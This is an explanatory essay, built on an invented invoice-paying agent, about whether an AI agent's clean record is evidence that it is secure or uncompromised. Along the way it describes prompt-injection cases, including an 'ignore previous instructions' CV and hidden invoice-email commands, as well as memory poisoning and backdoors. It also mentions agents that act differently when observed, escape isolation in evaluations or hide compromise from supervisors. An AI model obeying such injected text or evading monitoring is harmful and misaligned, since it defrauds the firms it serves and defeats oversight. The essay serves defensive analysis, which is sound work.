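# Can an AI agent's good behaviour be evidence that it is secure?

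## One clean record, four possible histories

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, code or payments, over several steps and often without anyone approving each one. Firms use agents to answer customers, write software and move money, and each firm has to decide how much authority to give its agent. The easiest evidence to get is the agent's past behaviour, which works well enough for judging whether it is competent but less well for judging whether it is secure against people who want to turn it against its owner. An agent that nobody has attacked can behave exactly like one that has withstood attacks, and so can an agent that an attacker already controls.

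Suppose a firm has an agent that reads the accounts-payable inbox, matches each invoice to an order and pays it. The agent can pay up to $5,000 by itself, and anything larger goes to a member of staff. After twelve months without an incident, the finance director wants to raise the limit to $50,000. The firm's evidence is the agent's record, which consists of its replies, its tool calls (the requests it sends to other software), the logs and the payments. The record is clean, meaning that nobody has noticed any misbehaviour in it.

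The firm is invented, but the arrangement is current. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company that gives one AI access to email, purchasing and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. A fraudster then has to get past only the agent, instead of both the employee who opens the invoice and another who releases the money.

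### The agent and the ways in

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model produces text. The scaffolding turns some of that text into actions, then adds the results to what the model reads before its next step. Any outside content in those results can therefore influence what the agent does next.

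An adversary is a person or program trying to make the agent serve ends its owner would reject, and it can attack in four main places. Anyone who can email the invoice agent can put text in front of its model. The agent's memory, the notes it carries from one task to the next, can hold a planted instruction long after the original email is gone. Its tools may include an add-on that contains harmful code or an outside service that returns false answers. And the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of some trigger.

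Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that within ten days in July 2026, four research teams broke agents in four different ways, including by poisoning their memory. An attack may also enter at one place and do its damage at another. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, gives the example of a malicious document that influences the model's reasoning, stays in memory and eventually leads to an unauthorised action.

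The first attack to understand for an agent that reads a public inbox is prompt injection, which plants instructions in material the agent reads. David C explains it with a recruiter's tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The developer instructs the model to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. This can happen because a language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the owner's instructions and a stranger's. A database, by contrast, can keep commands apart from stored data, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody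 will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to reduce its likelihood and its impact.

Attackers are already aiming injections at invoice handling. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The visible part of each message was ordinary fraud, an invoice for about $88,000 seemingly forwarded to a financial controller by their own chief executive. The message also contained invisible text instructing any agent that read it to forward the email, with its PDF, to what looked like an accounts-payable address. Other injections rely more on plausibility than on concealment. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that posed as a meeting follow-up and mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had "full authorization"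 to look up and submit employee details. It worked 50% of the time in testing against ChatGPT.

A takeover occurs when an attack gives an adversary full or partial control of the agent's actions. It may last just long enough to forward one email, or for months.

### Secure and intact

The finance director has to determine whether the agent would resist an attack and whether anyone other than the firm controls it now. Asking "can we trust it?" combines these two separate questions.

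An agent is *secure* if it can resist a stated class of attacks. Security is a disposition, like the strength of a lock, so an agent can have it or lack it even if nobody has ever attacked it. An agent is *intact* if no adversary currently controls it, a state that a single email can change.

Suppose the invoice agent would obey any hidden instruction it encountered, but has never encountered one. It is insecure but intact, and every payment it has made is correct. Now suppose that in the ninth month an email planted an instruction in its memory to send the payment for any invoice over $20,000 to a particular account. Because of the limit, no invoice of that size has reached the agent's own payment step. The agent is no longer intact, but every payment it has made is still correct.

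An agent can also remain under an attacker's control after it becomes secure against the attack that compromised it. This would happen if the firm now installed a better model that refuses instructions found in emails but trusts its own saved notes, and carried over the old memory.

Not everyone defines security as a disposition. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "fundamentally a property of an agent's behavior over time". The paper rightly criticises checking each action in isolation, since a series of permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. But if the phrase is used as a definition, twelve months without an incident could count as twelve months of security even if nobody attacked the agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what the finance director needs to know. It argues that where a single incident can do severe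 damage, what matters is whether the firm can rule out certain actions, even when an adversary is trying to cause them, and an agent's usual behaviour does not settle that.

### The four histories

Four quite different years could have produced the same clean record.

1. *Never attacked.* No attack that would have beaten an insecure agent ever reached this one.
2. *Attacked and held.* Such attacks came, and the agent resisted them.
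3. *Taken over, with the harm unseen.* An attack succeeded and did damage that nobody noticed.
4. *Taken over and waiting.* An attack succeeded, and the adversary has not yet used it.

An agent could go a year without an attack on its security even if its inbox receives a lot of fraud. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a single campaign of more than a million emails, which Microsoft found in August 2026, in which fake executives told accounts-payable departments to make payments of nearly $50,000. The lures Microsoft described were designed to persuade people. An agent that checks every invoice against an order could reject thousands of them without anyone having tested whether it obeys hidden instructions. Mail filters also remove some attacks before the agent sees them, so stopping those attacks isn't evidence that the agent is secure.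 If this is what happened, the agent hasn't been compromised, but we don't know whether it is secure.

The finance director would like to believe that the agent was attacked and resisted, which is plausible with a good current model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of attacks delivered directly through chat, but higher rates when attacks came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an agent that reads mail. An agent that did resist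 is intact, at least as far as those attacks go, and the firm has some evidence that it is secure against similar ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same attacks would have succeeded against an insecure agent.

A firm will miss harm that falls outside what it looks at. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring agents at the operating-system level, gives an example involving a tampered add-on. The agent's own log shows one successful tool call, but the operating system's log shows a program opening the machine's private login key and then connecting to an outside server. Similarly, the invoice agent could pay every bill correctly while copying the firm's contracts to a competitor.

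The damage can also come from a person acting on the agent's output. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case reported by the security company Barracuda, in which hidden text in an invoice email instructed the AI summarising it to add a fake priority task changing a vendor's payment details. An employee who acted on that summary would send the money to the attacker, and the agent's payment log would contain nothing wrong.

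A takeover that has not yet caused harm is even harder to find. The instruction planted in the ninth month is one example. Baek and colleagues also describe backdoors that lie dormant during ordinary evaluation and activate only under particular triggers. Whether the harm is hidden or still to come, an agent under an adversary's control is not intact, and it was not secure against the attack that compromised it.

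More than one of these histories may occur in the same year. The agent might resist crude attacks in the spring and be compromised by a better one in the autumn, so proof that it once resisted an attack would not show that it is uncompromised now.

### Mistakes, and people who choose their moment

Some failures involve no adversary. Hong and colleagues distinguish security from safety by the source of the risk. Security requirements constrain what a system does in the presence of an adversary, while safety requirements limit the harm it does through accidents and faults. A rule's wording is not enough to tell which kind it is. In their example, an attacker can get an agent to break the rule "refunds above $50 require approval", but the agent can also break it by honest mistake. The invoice agent could lose the same amount by paying a bill twice because two copies arrived, which is a safety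 failure, or by paying a forged bill because it followed instructions in hidden text, which is a security failure.

Other bodies distinguish safety from security differently. NIST counts an uncompromised model that pursues the wrong objective by itself among the security risks of agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites an incident in which agents in internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To the people who cleaned up afterwards, the incident looked like a break-in, but it was a safety failure if the test is whether an adversary started it.

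What the firm can learn from a record depends on the source of the risk. Things that make the agent misread an invoice, such as a poor scan or an unfamiliar date format, turn up in the mail at some rate. If next year's invoices resemble last year's, a year of correct payments is good evidence that mistakes will stay rare. Averages are the right measure of this kind of risk. In one of Hong and colleagues' benchmarks, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. A firm worried only about accidents on similar tasks could expect a similar gain.

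Attackers choose what they send, so an attacker who knows about a weakness that ordinary invoices would expose once in a decade can trigger it on the first morning with a single email. Baek and colleagues make a related point about groups of agents working together, where a compromised member can conceal its behaviour from supervisors and act differently towards different peers. They call this qualitatively different from independent error.

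An adversary can also choose when to attack, and a rise in the payment limit is an obvious time. Under the old $5,000 limit, the invoices in the campaign that Microsoft found would have gone to a member of staff however the agent judged them. OpenAI describes similar caps, fixed limits on the refunds a customer can receive, as a way to contain the damage when someone misleads an agent. The invoice agent built its clean record under such a cap, which protected the firm whether or not the agent could resist an attack and left attackers little to gain by trying. Under the new $50,000 limit, attackers have more to gain, because a fake invoice for slightly less than that can go through without anyone else checking it. The planted instruction about invoices over $20,000 can also take effect for the first time. An adversary who expects the finance director to raise the limit therefore has a reason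 to keep the agent's payments correct until then.

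## When a clean record counts as evidence

An insecure agent can also have a clean year, so the strength of a clean record as evidence of security depends on how much more probable the record is if the agent is secure than if it isn't. According to what philosophers call the Law of Likelihood, an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the odds that the agent is secure by this factor gives the updated odds, so a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

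The philosopher Elliott Sober has applied this law to gaps in the fossil record. If two living species share an ancestor, creatures intermediate between them probably once existed, and finding a fossil of one is good evidence for the shared ancestor. Failing to find one is evidence against it, but usually very weak evidence, because fossils form so rarely that diggers would probably have found none either way. Suppose they had a 1% chance of finding an intermediate if there was a common ancestor, and no chance otherwise. Finding nothing then has probability 0.99 under common ancestry and 1 under separate ancestry, so it favours separate ancestry by a factor of only 1.01. If nobody dug, both probabilities are 1 and the missing fossil is not evidence for either hypothesis.

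A long test can have the same weakness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a perfect score on a 520-prompt benchmark separates a better model from a worse one. Each prompt is an attempt to get a harmful answer out of the model. If the worse model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and the better one once in 2,000, both will usually get a perfect score, so a perfect score raises the odds on the better model by a factor of only 1.3. With rates of one in 100 and one in 200, it raises those odds by a factor of almost 14, because the worse model has almost no chance of a perfect score.

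Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, starts from the test rather than from a pair of hypotheses. At minimum, she says, nobody has evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out ways it could be false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim. One of her examples is a Duke University model for choosing cancer treatments. According to a student who raised the alarm, its developers dropped more than half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best, so the model was bound to look accurate.

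Mayo calls the full requirement severity: the claim must agree with the data, and it would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. She gives the example of weighing herself after a trip to Britain. Three scales all show a gain of at least four pounds, and she believes them because all three also register the extra three pounds when she holds three copies of a one-pound book. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to stage a takeover and check whether it appeared in the log.

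### The factor for "secure"

Two quantities determine the probability that an insecure agent has a clean record. Exposure, *a*, is the probability that during the year someone made an attack that would have beaten an insecure agent. The detection probability, *d*, is the probability that, if a takeover had happened, it would have shown in the record by now.

If the agent is secure, the record is clean with probability 1, whether or not anyone attacked. If the agent is insecure, the record can be clean in two ways. With probability 1 − *a* no effective attack came. With probability *a* one did come and took the agent over, and the takeover then stayed out of sight with probability 1 − *d*. Adding the two gives

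(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *ad*,

so the Bayes factor for "secure" against "insecure" is

1 / (1 − *ad*).

The product *ad* is the probability that an insecure agent would have been caught, which is Mayo's severity for this simple case. The table starts from a 50% probability that the agent is secure.

| Exposure *a* | Detection *d* | Chance of catching an insecure agent, *ad* | Bayes factor | Probability that the agent is secure |
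|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1% | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.75% | 1.05 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 1.25 | 55.6% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 95% | 20 | 95.2% |

Because *a* and *d* multiply, a clean record is almost no evidence of security if either is near zero. For a firm with excellent monitoring and little exposure, it raises the probability of security from 50% to 51.2%. The increase is not much larger for a firm that was certainly attacked but has poor monitoring. The factor can't exceed 1/(1 − *d*) even with certain exposure, or 1/(1 − *a*) even with perfect monitoring.

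*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists reasons why an unsafe system might have no recorded harm: limited use, conservative operators, incomplete reporting and chance. Limited use and conservative operators keep *a* low, and incomplete reporting keeps *d* low. Even when both are high, some insecure agents escape notice by chance (one in twenty in the table's last row).

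Under Kaur's rule, applied to this decision, the factor the finance director needs is the prior odds that the agent is insecure, multiplied by the cost of wrongly trusting it relative to the cost of a needless delay. Suppose that raising the limit for an insecure agent would cost the firm 100 times as much as keeping the limit on a secure one. If the prior odds are even, the director needs a factor of 100, but with *d* at 0.95 no clean record can provide more than 20.

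### What the factor takes for granted

The formula treats a secure agent as one that nobody could have taken over during the year. That holds only if no attack succeeded from outside the class of attacks that "secure" refers to. The conclusion also applies only to that class. The security researcher Cormac Herley argues that no observation can show a system to be secure against every kind of attack.

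The formula also assumes that a secure agent makes no mistakes, but real agents sometimes make them, such as paying an invoice twice. Suppose that such mistakes spoil the record with probability *m*, whether or not the agent is secure and whether or not anyone attacks it. A secure agent then has a clean record with probability 1 − *m*, an insecure one with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *ad*), and *m* cancels out of the ratio. These mistakes therefore make clean records rarer, but a clean record is still equally strong evidence of security. They cause more trouble when the record isn't clean, because someone then has to work out whether a wrong payment was a mistake or a theft.

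Treating "insecure" as a single alternative is a bigger simplification. Mayo (2025) objects in *Severe Testing* that a Bayes factor can strongly favour a claim over its rival when the two don't cover all the possibilities. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it supports "90% of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite factor. But it does little to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% of swans are white.

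The 95.2% in the table has this weakness because it compares a secure agent only with one that any effective attack would take over. Suppose we add an agent that gives way to one attack in ten, and assume there was exactly one attack in the year. With *d* at 0.95, that agent has a clean record with probability 0.905, so the record favours "secure" over it by a factor of only 1.1. If the director starts with 50% on "secure" and 25% on each kind of insecure agent, the clean record raises "secure" to 67.7%. Most of the remaining probability is on the slightly insecure agent, which is still weak enough for an attacker who can send a hundred emails.

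Mayo's other objection is that Bayes factors are insensitive to how the evidence was selected. Suppose a vendor has installed the same agent at twenty firms and shows the finance director the record from one where nothing went wrong. With *ad* at 0.95, an insecure agent has a 5% chance of a clean year at any one firm. If the twenty firms' years are independent, it has a 64% chance of a clean year at one or more of them. The vendor could therefore probably have found a clean record to show even if the agent were insecure, and the Bayes factor for "secure" is about 1.6 instead of 20. So the Bayes factor does reflect the selection in this example, provided the director describes the observation as "the vendor could find a clean record among twenty" and not as "this record is clean".

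Mayo also insists that a claim can be probable and still poorly tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle was probable, perhaps even necessary, well before they properly tested for it in about 2012. If the director starts out 99% sure that the agent is secure because it runs on a good current model, a year like the one in the table's first row raises that figure only to 99.01%. Almost all of that confidence comes from what the director already believed about the model, so the director should not count the year of correct payments as a second reason for it.

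### The factor for "intact"

Whether someone controls the agent now needs its own calculation. Let *c* be the probability of a takeover before anyone looks at the record. An intact agent leaves a clean record with probability 1 on the same assumptions as before, and an agent under an adversary's control leaves one with probability 1 − *d*. By Bayes' rule, a clean record reduces the probability of a takeover from *c* to

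*c*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *cd*).

Exposure doesn't appear separately because *c* already includes it. If *c* is 10%, a clean record lowers the probability to 8.2% when *d* is 0.2 and to 0.6% when *d* is 0.95.

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, propose running an update of this kind continuously on company networks, revising the probability of an attack as alerts arrive or fail to arrive. If the prior probability of an attack is 2% and an intruder would trigger an alert about 90% of the time, the absence of an alert lowers the probability to about 0.2%.

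The same clean record can nearly settle whether the agent is intact while leaving its security wide open. Suppose the agent is as likely to be secure as not, exposure is 20%, and *d* is 0.95. The prior probability of a takeover is then half of 20%, or 10%. After a clean year the probabilities are:

- 55.2% that the agent is secure
- 44.2% that it is insecure but nobody has taken it over
- 0.6% that it is insecure and under an adversary's control

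The director could reasonably let this agent continue under the $5,000 limit, since it is very probably working for the firm. Raising the limit is riskier, because there is still a 45% chance that an attack on the agent would succeed.

Someone can always suggest a takeover so careful that it would never show in the record. A clean record has probability 1 under that hypothesis, just as it does if the agent is intact, so it can't be evidence against such a takeover. Mayo discusses a similar case from the statistician Richard Royall. If the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of diamonds, the Law of Likelihood favours the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the deck is normal, by a factor of 52. Most people would still believe the deck was normal, because trick decks are rare. The director can likewise think an invisible takeover improbable because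 it would take skill and patience, but that judgement has to come from outside the record.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) apply this slogan to AI agents. Malware often checks whether it is running in an analyst's sandbox, an isolated machine for watching suspicious programs, and behaves harmlessly if it is. Aonzo and colleagues think agents could come to do something similar, and that a lack of visible misbehaviour is especially poor evidence when the system can adapt to being observed.

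Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in a passage that Econlib quotes: "absence of evidence is always evidence of absence." He argues that the probability of a hypothesis before anyone looks for a sign of it is a weighted average of its probability after seeing the sign and its probability after not seeing it. If seeing the sign would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it, by an amount that depends on how likely the sign was to appear.

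The two formulas support Yudkowsky on the literal question. For security, the slogan is strictly true only when *ad* is zero, meaning that either no effective attack could have come or no takeover could have shown up in the record. For whether the agent is intact, it is strictly true only when *d* is zero. Otherwise a clean record is some evidence, though often so little that the slogan is good practical advice. A factor of 1.01, for example, does not justify raising a payment limit. But the slogan is bad advice in the table's last row, where ignoring the record would discard a factor of 20.

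Adaptation matters because it lowers *d*. Suppose the firm's monitoring would catch 95% of takeovers by careless attackers but only 20% of those by an adversary who knows what it looks for. If the agent was certainly attacked, a clean record favours "secure" by a factor of 20 against careless attackers but only 1.25 against the informed adversary. It lowers a 10% probability of takeover to 0.6% in the first case and 8.2% in the second. Aonzo and colleagues advise evaluators to run the same tasks in several test environments and report the worst result, which helps avoid relying on a value of *d* that holds only against careless attackers.

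A clean record can even count slightly against an agent if we stop assuming that an uncompromised agent makes no mistakes. Suppose an uncompromised invoice agent makes a noticeable mistake in 30% of years, while an adversary controlling it checks every payment so carefully that anything odd shows in only 10% of years. A clean year is then more likely under the adversary (90% versus 70%), so it raises the probability of a takeover from 10% to 12.5%. Mistakes cancelled out earlier because they were equally common with or without a takeover, but here the adversary has a reason to prevent them.

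### When nobody knows *a* or *d*

The finance director has no measured value for *a* or *d*, but for many decisions an upper limit is enough. The factor for "secure" rises with both, so an upper limit on either also limits the factor. If the security team is confident that at most half of all takeovers would show up in the logs, the factor can't exceed 2, however heavily criminals attacked the agent. A clean record could then raise a 50% probability of "secure" to at most 66.7%, and couldn't lower a 10% probability of takeover below 5.3%. That may be enough for the director to turn down the request.

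Lower bounds on exposure and detection, by contrast, set a minimum for the factor. If the firm can establish that exposure was at least 0.8 and detection at least 0.7, the factor is at least 2.3 and "secure" is at least 69.4% probable. Kaur recommends measuring how often a test catches a problem by running it on a positive control, a reference model known to have the problem, just as Mayo weighed the books. This can overstate how often the test catches the problem if the real target behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. It is harder to establish how often the test would fail a safe model, so Kaur suggests using an upper bound for that rate, which errs towards giving a clean result too little weight.

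A director who can only guess at *d* should average the probabilities of a clean record, not the factors. Suppose exposure was certain and *d* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.95. An insecure agent would then have a clean record with probability 0.8 or 0.05, which averages to 0.425, so the factor is about 2.4. Averaging the two factors, 1.25 and 20, would wrongly give 10.6. The correct factor is much closer to 1.25 than to 20 because the possibility of poor monitoring affects it far more than the possibility of good monitoring.

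The search for Air France Flight 447 shows the danger of overconfidence about *d*. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard (Stone and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*). Its flight recorders carried beacons that should have emitted sound under water, but ships listened for them and heard nothing. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that this search seems to have covered the crash site and that the beacons had failed. He argues that later searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because ships had already covered it. They found it in April 2011, using a different technology.

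In their *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone and colleagues explain that a proper analysis of the failed search would have allowed for both dead beacons and working beacons that the ships had missed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 50% chance that the wreck lay in the search area, and that ships would hear working beacons 95% of the time. If the beacons certainly worked, one silent pass lowers the 50% to 4.8%, and a second lowers it to about 0.2%. If there was a one-in-four chance that the beacons were dead, the first silent pass lowers it only to 22.3% and the second to 20.1%, because dead beacons would be silent both times. Similarly, if the invoice agent's log doesn't record connections to outside servers, the finance director can't discover by rereading it that an attacker took over the agent and copied the firm's contracts to one.

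## Whether any observation can show that a system is secure

Suppose we knew that criminals attacked the invoice agent last year and that its logs would have shown any takeover. A clean record would then show that not every effective attack would beat the agent. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that neither this record nor any other observation could show that the agent is secure.

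Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, sorts everything that protects an asset into a secure set and an insecure set. For example, the password on a bank account is in the secure set if nothing bad will ever happen to the account, and in the insecure set otherwise.

1. Security concerns the future, with no end date. Someone who calls a password secure means that nobody will guess it, as well as that nobody has.
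2. If a prediction has no deadline, waiting can't refute it. "Someone will guess this six-character password" comes true on the day someone does. Until then, it may simply not have happened yet.
3. So nobody can observe that a password is in the secure set. A guessed password goes into the insecure set, and an unguessed one stays unclassified.
4. To refute "X is necessary for security", we would need to find something secure that lacks X. Since we can never observe that anything is secure, we can't refute the claim, whatever X is.

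Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't show that the password is secure, nor does it refute a website's rule that a secure password needs eight characters. Such rules accumulate because new attacks can always justify adding one, while no experience can justify dropping one. They can also become hard to follow. Remembering a different random password for each of 100 accounts, even at a modest 40 bits each, would mean remembering as much as the first 1,362 places of pi. Experience can't refute a vendor's claim that no agent is secure without an injection filter either, because a firm that went a year without a filter and had no incidents may only have been lucky.

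Herley defines the set of secure systems by what will happen, so it would include a gullible invoice agent that nobody ever attacks. The finance director wants to know what an attacker *could* do. But even if security is defined that way, no observation can show that a system is secure, because nobody can observe that something cannot happen.

The argument rules out certainty but not evidence, since a record can favour "secure" by a factor of 20 without contradicting any of the four steps. Herley also acknowledges that observation can settle a claim with a deadline once the deadline has passed. By the start of 2028, we can know whether anyone guessed a certain password before then, but someone who had to choose a password in 2026 needed the answer earlier.

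### When nobody recognises the bad outcome

Herley assumes that we recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, and says that otherwise no statement about outcomes could be refuted. The assumption is reasonable for a bank account, since the customer can see that money is missing without knowing how the thief got in. It is less reasonable for an agent. If the invoice agent pays every bill correctly while copying the firm's contracts to a competitor, a bad outcome has occurred without anyone recognising it.

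The instruction planted in the agent's memory in the ninth month is a less clear case. If only a stolen payment counts as a bad outcome, the bad outcome is still to come and Herley's argument applies. If losing control of the agent counts, the bad outcome happened in the ninth month and nobody noticed.

Agents are therefore a harder case than Herley's. In his password example, only the future is in doubt, but a firm may not know whether its agent has already been taken over, so putting a deadline on a security prediction helps less. Suppose the firm predicts that nobody will take over the agent before 2028, and its monitoring would reveal only 20% of takeovers. If one takeover happens before then, there is an 80% chance that the firm will miss it, and the prediction will still look true in 2028.

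Whether the agent is intact depends only on its present state, so someone could in principle settle the question today by inspecting its memory, tools and weights. But a planted instruction or a backdoor is hard to recognise, even for someone looking straight at it. To show that the agent is secure, the firm would have to overcome both this difficulty and the difficulty that the future is endless.

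### Claims that can lose

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), recommend claims about outcomes, because observation can contradict them. In *Science of Security* (2018), a talk on their joint work, van Oorschot advises talking about observable outcomes instead of using ambiguous words like "secure", and naming the specific attacks that a defence is supposed to stop. In a 2017 interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley suggests trying to describe the evidence that would convince you that you were wrong about a policy. If you can't, he thinks the policy has a real problem.

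The history of password rules supports this advice. In 1979 two researchers recommended mixing capitals, digits and special characters to stop people from choosing English words. According to Herley and van Oorschot, hardly anyone checked for three decades whether the rule made passwords harder to guess. When researchers finally measured this, the rule didn't have the predicted effect. Another team found that after a forced password change, attackers could often guess the new password from the old one. NIST's 2017 guidelines discourage both practices. Despite all this research, someone could still have maintained that a secure password needs special characters, but not that special characters make people's passwords harder to guess.

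Naming an outcome to measure isn't always enough to test a defence. Herley points out that equal outcomes for passengers on ships with and without lifeboats don't show that lifeboats are useless, because lifeboats make a difference only if a ship sinks. Similarly, firms with and without an injection filter will do equally well if nobody sends them injections. Rare attacks also make defences hard to test. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, finding out whether a defence works could require watching millions of users for several years.

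Herley's partial solution is to state the conditions under which the defence should make a visible difference. For example, the claim "The filter reduces wrong payments when emails with hidden instructions reach the agent" can turn out to be false. The conditions must be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whenever the defence holds, someone can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

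### Is refutation too narrow a standard?

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, agree with many of Herley and van Oorschot's recommendations but think the recommendations rest on outdated philosophy. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if an observation could refute it. Spring and colleagues reply that few useful statements in biology or sociology are precise enough for a single observation to refute them. They also object that Popper's standard does not help with designing reliable observations, which they consider the more important problem.

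They would rather ask whether the evidence justifies a generalisation. That evidence can come from experiments, case studies or statistics, and from knowledge of the mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how their interactions produce the result. One of their examples is a meter that tells people how strong their new password is. In a laboratory, people who saw the meter chose better passwords. In a longer field study, where the passwords protected something of little value, the meter had no discernible effect. Working out which accounts the meter helps with would be more useful than calling its benefit "refuted".

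This reply doesn't undermine the argument about deadlines. Herley explicitly takes no position on whether Popper's standard marks the boundary of science, and the four steps don't depend on that standard. However many kinds of evidence we collect, we can't observe an endless future.

The reply does more damage to Herley's view that an irrefutable claim is, on its own, worthless as a reason for adopting a defence. No observation could refute the claim that someone will guess the six-letter password, yet there is good reason to want a longer one wherever a file of scrambled passwords might leak. Six letters chosen at random give about 309 million possibilities. A thief who has stolen the retailer's file and can test a billion guesses a second will find the password in under a second. A thief limited to ten guesses a day on the login page would need more than 80,000 years to try every possibility,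 which could explain Herley's fifteen quiet years.

Herley could answer that the calculation assumes a stolen file, and that "someone will steal the file" is another prediction without a deadline. That is true, but it only makes the conclusion conditional on the theft. Herley recommends stating conditions anyway, so the two sides differ less in practice than in philosophy.

Spring and colleagues are also right that refutations need interpretation. If the invoice agent pays a stranger, the firm has to find out whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a tampered add-on or a clerk who entered the wrong account number. Only the hidden instruction would refute a claim about prompt injection. Herley and van Oorschot themselves say it would be simplistic to treat falsification as the final answer to what counts as science.

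### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof, unlike observation, can cover cases that nobody has tried. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, list three things that "security" might mean: withstanding the attacks that actually occur in a fixed period, withstanding all possible attacks, or withstanding every attack feasible for someone with specified powers. A clean record is evidence about the attacks that actually occurred. A proof can establish resistance to an attacker with specified powers, but only for a formal model of the system. Non-experts who hear "proved secure" tend to think of all possible attacks.

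Murray and van Oorschot's main example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved that its code does what its specification requires. In February 2018, the pair found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own site explained that the proofs do not guarantee this.

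In 2013 researchers also proved that the seL4 kernel stops information from leaking between programs that should be isolated. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of code and the proof 200,000. Spectre, an attack on processors, became public in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. It discards the results if the prediction is wrong, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can work out secrets from those traces by timing its own access to memory.

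Böhme describes Spectre as violating seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the guarantee covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing. Both descriptions are fair, because Spectre could make a real machine running seL4 leak secrets without refuting the theorem.

Other proofs can fail to protect real systems in the same way. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a formally verified system whose model assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. "Row-hammer" attacks change cells without writing to them. Herley and van Oorschot describe a successful attack on a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, after other researchers had proved the variant secure. The proof's model left out differences in how real software reports errors, and the attackers used those differences to recover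 small pieces of encrypted text.

Researchers can extend a proof to cover a newly discovered channel, but the extension brings its own assumptions. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes ongoing work to prove that seL4 can prevent timing leaks. The proof assumes that the processor has instructions to clear the traces one program leaves before another runs. The team found that the x86 and Arm processors it examined lacked some of the necessary features, and is now working with a research processor that has them.

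Proofs are still valuable because they let attackers and reviewers concentrate on the assumptions. With seL4, a reviewer can set aside thousands of lines of code and check whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. For the invoice agent, the most promising target for a proof is the payment software around the model. The firm might prove that this software never releases more than $5,000 without a staff member's approval, whatever text the model produces. That limit would hold against prompt injection, poisoned memory and backdoors, provided that the agent can't get hold of a staff member's approval key. However, the proof would not prevent theft below the limit, such as a $4,900 payment to a thief.

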